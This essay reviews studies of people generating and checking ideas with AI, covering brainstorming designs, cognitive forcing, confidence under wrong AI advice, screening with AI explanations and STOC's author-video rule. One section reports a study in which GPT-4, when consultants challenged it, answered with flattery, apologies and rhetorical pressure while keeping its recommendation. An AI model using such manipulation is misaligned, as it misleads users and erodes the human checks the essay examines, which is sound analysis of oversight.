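Questions and rewriting clearly improved quality in both experiments, while suggestions and ordinary chat did not. The result for ordinary chat matters most in practice because most people use chatbots that way. It differs from Lee and Chung's finding that ChatGPT users had more creative ideas. Maier and colleagues think this is because their tasks were harder and pasting the instructions into the chat window wasn't enough.

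In the car experiment, having the chatbot rewrite ideas produced the highest quality for the least effort, but it made different people's ideas more alike. The researchers compared each idea before and after the chatbot's help. Rewriting moved ideas closer to the average starting idea, suggestions did so to a lesser extent, and questions moved ideas further away from it.

The second experiment only partly replicated this result. Questions again led to more varied ideas than one-step rewriting, but suggestions now led to even more variety, one standard deviation above rewriting. People using ordinary chat also had more varied ideas than people answering questions, by about half a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted the opposite and tested only for that, so the paper reports their prediction as unsupported. Some of the variety in ordinary chat may have come from people straying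 from the task. Overall, questions lead to more varied ideas than one-step rewriting, but they aren't reliably the best way to get variety.

The students also rated how likely they would be to buy each product. The average was 2.51 for ideas developed through questions and 2.34 for ideas from people without AI. One-step rewriting averaged 2.24, despite its high quality scores, while a version that let people choose between drafts at several stages averaged 2.50. These comparisons are exploratory, but they are a reason not to judge a method by quality scores alone.

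How much people contributed may explain some of these differences. Maier and colleagues examined 20 conversations for each version in the car experiment. When the chatbot rewrote ideas, 90% of people accepted its text without adding anything, whereas everyone added something substantial when it asked questions. One person had suggested using a car's cameras for video calls. After the chatbot mentioned that the cameras could work in low light and infrared, the person developed the idea into a personal security system that could detect threats.

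Answering the AI's questions took much more effort than having it rewrite an idea, but about as much as working alone. It also didn't seem to lower people's confidence in their creativity. After the car task, creative self-efficacy averaged 5.1 out of 7 with questions, 4.8 without AI and 4.6 with rewriting, though the difference between questions and no AI could be due to chance.

The version that asked questions also supplied facts and analogies, which may explain much of its effect. The researchers also built software to keep the conversation on track, which they say a single prompt couldn't have done. The experiment therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion that people should just tell their usual chatbot to ask them questions.

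*Towards AI as Colleagues* (Quan, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) tested a different design, in which several AI "colleagues" with different professional backgrounds talk to the user and to one another. Twenty people used both this system and a single chatbot, and rated their own results higher for quality and novelty when they worked with the AI colleagues. People's ratings of their own work have often differed from independent ratings, so this is better evidence that participants liked the system than that it improved their ideas.

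### Prompts for more varied ideas

People who want more varied ideas from an ordinary chatbot can change their prompt. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of a step-by-step prompt that De Freitas and colleagues wrote in 2025. With this prompt, the model first lists 30 ideas by title only, then revises them to be bolder and more different from one another, and finally describes each in a short paragraph.

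This prompt made the models' lists reach new categories of idea about 8% faster. When the models were also playing ordinary people, the gain was about 6% and could have been due to chance. Even without the prompt, the role-playing models' lists reached new categories more slowly. Giving a model different roles might still make one list differ from the next, which this test doesn't measure.

Terwiesch and colleagues also found that step-by-step prompting made GPT-4o's ideas modestly more varied. Asking for a single idea per session made them less varied, probably because the model had no record of its earlier ideas and so couldn't avoid repeating them. Telling the model to adopt eccentric personalities gave no consistent benefit, but having a person guide it through exploring the problem helped.

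These prompts take almost no effort to use, but somebody has to read the longer list, and a bolder idea isn't necessarily a better one. If everyone in a company pastes in the same prompt, their lists may still overlap.

### Making people stop before they accept

Other methods are used when someone is deciding whether the AI's work is good enough. One is cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can continue. It comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a hospital might require doctors to name an alternative diagnosis before they settle on one.

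Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people consider why an AI might be wrong reduced overreliance on it more than showing them explanations did. But people often found the most effective versions of this approach frustrating or cumbersome.

Looking for a gentler version, Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. For each task, the AI supplied a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans, such as a missing essential step, and the drafts followed the faulty plans.

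Before giving their final verdict, some people had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. Others had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one. Neither exercise clearly reduced overreliance compared with doing no exercise, although the paper's abstract says that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance".

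A further analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. According to the text, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback, although the unadjusted figures rank them first for accuracy. People also appear more accurate in this analysis when the plan contained an error, but less accurate in the unadjusted figures.

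Both reversals would make sense if the analysis predicted inaccurate feedback and the paper mislabelled it. Looking for assumptions would then have roughly halved the odds of a mistake, which would be a strong result. Until Ghosh and colleagues clarify this, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

Overall mental workload didn't differ clearly between the groups, though people found doing both exercises more demanding than looking for assumptions alone. They rated the combination most helpful, although it didn't make them clearly more accurate. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried each exercise and had also worked without either, half preferred looking for assumptions. One person said the "what if" question had interrupted their thinking.

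Looking for assumptions seems easy to try when choosing among AI ideas. A team considering a loyalty app could ask what the chatbot had assumed about customers, for instance that they already use apps to shop. But Ghosh and colleagues tested plans with known errors, and an idea with sound assumptions can still be dull.

### Showing people how they use AI

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, did not restrict the AI's help and told people how they were using it. In their experiment, 704 people practised ten fraction problems and then solved six more without help. The AI gave guidance by default and a complete answer only on request.

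One group received metacognitive feedback, which is meant to help people monitor their own thinking. After each practice problem, they got a short note on how they had used the AI, what that meant for their practice and one thing to notice next time. If the AI had done the working, for example, they might be told that they had practised reading a solution rather than finding one. A second group earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for. A third group had both the feedback and the points reduction. Of the two comparison groups, one had ordinary access to the AI and the other had no AI.

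| Group | People | Used AI at least once | Practice problems with a complete answer requested | Solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 69% | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 67% | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 138 | 61% | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 139 | 53% | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer. Taken together, the two groups with feedback also solved about 5 percentage points more of the final problems than the two AI groups without it, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to nearly 11 points. This difference was statistically significant only because the researchers had predicted an improvement and used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction.

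People who got the feedback did not do clearly better than those who had practised without AI. At best, the feedback made up for a small disadvantage from having the AI, and that disadvantage could be due to chance. Liu, Christian and colleagues' fraction experiments found larger drops after AI help, perhaps partly because most AI users in their improved version mainly wanted answers. In this study, fewer than 40% of people with ordinary access ever asked for a complete answer.

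Feedback also didn't make people better at judging their own performance. Before the final test, everyone predicted how many of the six problems they would solve. All the groups underestimated, by 0.5 to 0.9 problems on average, and the differences in calibration were not significant. The groups also didn't clearly differ in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

The feedback notes may have worked by interrupting a habit of asking for complete answers. After asking for one, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The notes could have this effect without improving people's self-knowledge.

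The researchers designed the notes to take only seconds to read, and people who received them didn't report more mental effort than people with ordinary access to the AI. The points system discouraged people from using the AI at all, even for useful hints, and didn't improve their results. People on the points system also found the work harder than people with feedback did.

A similar note after a brainstorm could show someone how many ideas on their list came from the chatbot. This experiment didn't involve generating ideas, so whether the note would improve their next list is unknown.

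### Gohar and Utley's five steps

Gohar and Utley combine several of these approaches in a method they call FIXIT, which Utley described in their interview with ai:sight. They haven't reported testing the whole method. The table shows how much support each step has from other researchers.

| Step | Advice | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Focused problem | Describe the problem precisely | No direct test |
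| Individual ideas | Think alone before using AI | Good for ownership, some for confidence, indirect for quality |
| Context | Give the AI the background it needs | Indirect |
| Interactive conversation | Go back and forth, and ask for several answers | Mixed |
| Team decision | Develop and choose ideas together | Weak |

The Harvard Business Review version, *Don't Let Gen AI Limit Your Team's Creativity*, gives a slightly different list. It also recommends bringing in a guide from outside the company who knows AI. None of the experiments here tested that either.

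Stating the problem precisely is sensible advice, but too narrow a statement could rule out good ideas. For example, a company that asks how to improve its loyalty app might not get the suggestion to drop the app. An experiment could test how precise to be by giving people broad and narrow versions of the same problem.

*Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of context. The researchers asked 331 people to write a marketing campaign for an invented company selling lab-grown meat. Everyone completed a survey and an interview with an AI about their experience and working style. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that had all of this information, some of it or none.

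Campaigns written with the fully informed chatbot scored about 0.6 points higher for quality than those written with the uninformed one. Another language model did the scoring, but its scores agreed fairly well with those of 200 human experts (a correlation of 0.72). The informed chatbot's campaigns were not more varied overall, but those in the top third for quality were.

This finding supports giving a chatbot context, but the context here was about the user, whereas Gohar and Utley mainly mean context about the problem. The ChatGPT teams in their study had a dossier of background information and still didn't produce better ideas than the other teams. The survey and interview also take time, although a person might need to do them only once. People trusted the chatbot more when it had information about them, which is helpful if its advice is good but could lead them to rely on it too much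 if it isn't.

Kelley and colleagues found that people who sent the AI more messages produced better campaigns. This doesn't show that a longer conversation helps, because keener or more skilled people may have sent more messages. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, people who answered questions from GPT-4.1 did better than people without AI, but those who chatted with it freely did not. The kind of conversation therefore seems to matter more than having one. Utley's suggestion that people have the AI ask them four or five questions about the problem is closer to the method that worked.

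His other suggestion, pressing the "regenerate" button three or four times, has less support. Regenerating repeats the same request, and in Boussioux and colleagues' study that worked less well than asking GPT-4 for a different solution each time.

The evidence is weakest for deciding as a team. At Procter & Gamble, pairs with AI picked their best idea less often than pairs without it, so having a colleague doesn't guarantee a good choice. A team decision also takes several people's time. Thinking alone, gathering background and questioning the chatbot add to this, so the whole method loses much of the speed that makes AI attractive. That may be worthwhile for a new product but probably isn't for the name of a staff newsletter.

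## What does this mean for people who check AI proposals?

AI-assisted ideas often need someone's approval, such as that of a manager with a budget or a conference reviewer. That person works as a check only if her judgement is at least partly independent of the AI's. She also has to be able to notice the AI's mistakes and be willing to admit when she can't tell whether it is right.

Suppose an AI recommends whether to fund each of 100 product proposals, and 80 of its recommendations are right. A manager working alone would judge 70 correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The two would disagree on 38 proposals. The AI would be wrong on 14 of those and the manager on 24, so she would make more mistakes by always overruling the AI than by always accepting its recommendation. But if a colleague looked into all 38 and settled them correctly, only the six errors that the AI and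 the manager shared would remain.

If the manager instead reads the recommendations first and agrees with all of them, there are no disagreements to look into, and the company makes all 20 of the AI's mistakes. If the AI's descriptions of the proposals led her to miss 15 of the 20 mistakes, the colleague could correct only the other five.

### Wrong answers about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on whether people still admit doubt when an AI offers an answer. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Some, chosen at random, could get AI advice. In the last experiment, they saw the advice whether they wanted it or not. Everyone could decline to answer.

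The table shows how often people declined to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box blank. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
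| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People with AI also got fewer questions right. When no money was at stake, accuracy averaged 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Confidence, measured only in experiment 2, rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it.

The researchers set out to make the AI's advice wrong, so these figures don't measure the average effect of AI. They picked details too minor for people to have written much about online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, were often right about all but the hardest question, so someone who copied their answers might well have beaten the people without AI. The experiments show how people respond to an AI's errors, and most people failed to catch them. Some must also have given up answers they would have got right on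 their own, because accuracy would not have fallen if people had used the AI only where they had no idea.

Copying an answer is reasonable when a wrong guess costs nothing and chatbots usually know about films. The payments made it less reasonable, because answering was worthwhile only for someone who was more than 50% sure. People with money at stake were a little more careful. In experiment 3, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without, and their accuracy was 16% rather than 11%. But the figures imply that they still lost about six cents per question on average, while people without AI lost about half a cent.

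Ten cents is a small incentive, and a person approving a budget has more to lose. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't record whether anyone looked the answers up elsewhere. The bigger uncertainty is what happens when the AI is usually right, as it is in most workplaces that would consider using it. Marcoccia and colleagues point to experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied the AI's accuracy. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and paying people for accuracy reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

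### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

One possible remedy is to have the AI give its reasons, so that the person checking can look for flaws in them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, using a task much closer to approving ideas. They recruited 228 people to decide which of 48 entries to a health-equity competition at MIT Solve, which supports social ventures, were good enough for the next round. Some criteria were factual and others were matters of opinion.

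The researchers randomly varied whether screeners had no AI help, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or saw the recommendation with a written explanation. Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without it. On factual criteria, the explanations made no clear difference to how often screeners followed GPT-4. On matters of opinion, where explanations are harder to check, screeners followed GPT-4 12 percentage points more often when it gave one.

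*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners made better decisions when they had AI recommendations, with or without explanations, but the explanations brought no further improvement.

In a newer version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. The explanations led people to reject more entries that an expert panel would have let through. The two versions differ on whether recommendations with explanations are better than no AI, but neither reports a benefit from adding the explanations.

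According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the newer version by the consultancy Okoone, people who saw GPT-4's recommendations agreed with about 75% of them. People who hadn't seen them matched GPT-4's decisions 54% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. If these second-hand figures are right, seeing the recommendations removed almost half of the disagreements that might have exposed a mistake.

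A "mistake" in this study means a decision that the expert panel would not have made. But Si and colleagues found that experts' scores for written research proposals poorly predicted how the projects turned out. Some of the entries counted as wrongly rejected may therefore have deserved rejection, though nobody can know without funding them.

Lane and colleagues also tracked the screeners' mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on factual grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had seen an explanation. Looking closely may have helped them disagree, or people who already disagreed may have looked for reasons.

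Other experiments on explanations had mixed results. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a study in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers, and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that it was right. But in a revised version of the study, the differences between the four kinds of help were not statistically significant. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye-tracking showed that people given explanations spent less of their attention on the shift plan they were supposed to be checking, but they didn't accept the AI's advice any more often.

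### Asking the chatbot to check itself

People who doubt a chatbot's answer often ask the chatbot about it. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happens when they do in their 2025 paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 were probably those who challenged GPT-4's answers.

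The researchers examined 4,339 prompts and replies. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further challenges, GPT-4 used a wider mix of arguments, calculations and friendly remarks.

This is compatible with the research on sycophantic chatbots, because a chatbot can flatter someone and still keep to its answer. GPT-4, for example, told consultants "You are correct in your assessment" while arguing for its original choice.

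It's harder to say how much damage this did. A good adviser also defends a sound recommendation, so we would need to know how often consultants dropped a correct objection. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may give in more readily or argue more skilfully.

A chatbot's defence of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the same model produces both and uses its earlier answer as part of its input when writing the defence. Walsh reports the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat window and to use "judge agents", separate AI systems that look for faults in the first one's work.

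Asking a second AI provides a more independent check than asking the first one to reconsider, but perhaps not by much. Wenger and Kenett found that models from different companies produced very similar ideas, and they may share some mistakes too. The film experiments offer a more encouraging example. Asked which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, GPT-5.5 answered a scooter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 a Toyota Auris, and Gemini 3.5 Flash that she has no car of her own. All three were wrong, as she drives a Toyota Aygo, but anyone who compared the answers would have known to doubt them.

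### A conference that makes authors explain themselves

STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference that next meets in June 2027, is trying a safeguard aimed at the people who submit papers. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The committee expects that such authors couldn't explain their results or answer basic questions at the conference.

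Every submission to STOC therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. According to the *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes, with the author visible on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a person has to give the talk. Reviewers still mainly judge the written paper, according to the *Call for Papers*. They don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

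Other new rules limit each author to five papers and require authors to disclose any substantial use of AI. Reviewers may use AI too, but the committee expects them "to evaluate the work themselves".

The video restores some of the information about an author's expertise that a well-written paper used to provide. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* offers evidence that AI can weaken this kind of signal. Job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without AI, and evaluators judged their expertise. On average, the pitches written with AI gave evaluators less information about what the writers knew, although the researchers' theory allows for the opposite result in some conditions. It is harder to hand over a talk to a chatbot than a pitch, but an author could still read out a script that AI wrote.

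The rule tests whether authors understand their papers, not whether the papers are correct. A speaker may explain a sound proof badly or fluently present one with a gap they overlooked. The rule suits the committee's aim of having speakers who can answer questions. It may also catch some errors, since people often discover what they don't understand when they try to explain it.

Checking all this takes time. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. For 2027, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new limits, and STOC lists 1,665. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members. The committee calls the rules experiments, and authors won't hear its decisions until February 2027, so it's too early to say whether the videos help.

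A company could ask anyone who brings an AI-assisted proposal to explain, without the chatbot, which alternatives they rejected and why. This would at least distinguish people who questioned every draft from those who pasted in the first one.

### From brainstorming to oversight

Most experiments on idea generation don't test whether people can oversee an AI. Even if people who brainstorm with a chatbot choose less well, it takes a further argument to conclude that people can't be trusted to check its proposals, and that argument has both strengths and gaps.

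The best reason to connect generating ideas with AI to checking its proposals is that both can leave people dependent on how the AI frames a problem. Suppose a hospital asks a chatbot how to shorten waiting times, and it suggests ten ways to schedule appointments. A manager could examine all ten carefully, correctly find no errors, and approve the best without asking whether so many patients need appointments.

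Colombatto and colleagues' event-planning experiment supports this worry, because people who had seen an incomplete AI plan more often left out the steps that were missing from it. Adding reviewers won't help much if they all consult the same chatbot.

The Procter & Gamble finding on selection accuracy is weaker evidence about reviewers. AI users picked their best idea less often than pairs without AI, but they were choosing among ideas they had helped to write. A reviewer who did not help write a proposal has less reason to be attached to it.

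Professional checkers also have advantages that most participants in these experiments lacked. They may have years of training, a list of common faults to look for and a job that depends on finding them. But training doesn't necessarily protect them from these effects. Lane and colleagues found the same effects among 72 experts as among 156 other screeners. However, they counted employees, sponsors and reviewers of MIT Solve as experts, who don't necessarily know much about health technology.

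Some proposals are also much easier to check than others. An engineer can test a part until it breaks, and a computer can verify each step of a formal proof. Neither check depends on how confidently the AI described its proposal. The participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study might have done far better with a copy of the film. Somebody still has to decide whether the part or theorem is worth having, and the only way to test a new product may be to sell it.

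People can also rely on AI too little. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers and made less use of it than they could have. Teaching reviewers to distrust AI in general could therefore lead them to reject good advice. They need to be able to tell when AI is wrong, and most methods for slowing people down, such as the cognitive-forcing exercises that Ghosh and colleagues tested, haven't clearly improved that ability.

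### When the AI is better than the person checking it

The simplest argument for worrying less about oversight is that stronger models make fewer mistakes. In the example of the 100 proposals, the manager was right about 70 on her own and the AI was right about 80. If she had to choose between ignoring the AI and always agreeing with it, she should agree, because the company would make ten fewer mistakes. It would miss 14 AI errors that she could have caught, but it would avoid a larger number of her own.

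Now suppose the company buys a better AI that is right about 98 proposals. If the manager still judges independently, she will disagree with it about 31 times, and the AI will be wrong in only one or two of those cases. She will soon learn that when they disagree, she is nearly always wrong. It makes sense for her to defer each time, but if she always does, nobody will catch the AI's remaining errors.

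Whether that matters depends on how much harm the errors would do, which an average of 98% doesn't show. If investigating each disagreement costs £1,000, the company will spend about £22,000 for every AI error it corrects. That is far too much for choosing a mug slogan, but a small price for avoiding a product that injures people.

The calculation may also overestimate how well the manager catches errors, because it assumes that she can spot 70% of the AI's errors however rare they become. As AI improves, it probably stops making the obvious errors first, leaving those that people also tend to miss. Her skill may also fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI by practising the work that AI now does for them. Doctors' detection rates fell after they began using AI for colonoscopies, which is consistent with this argument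 but has other possible explanations.

A company that wants to keep the human check can have reviewers write down their own verdict before they see the AI's, as Okoone suggests, and let them answer "can't tell". This takes longer because reviewers have to think about every proposal, so it may be worth doing only for expensive proposals or a random sample.

A company that has people check an AI's recommendations should test whether the checking works. If 98 out of 100 recommendations are good, a manager who approves them all without reading them will be right 98 times, so the company learns very little from how often she agrees with the AI. To find out whether she reviews carefully, it could slip in ten recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many she catches.
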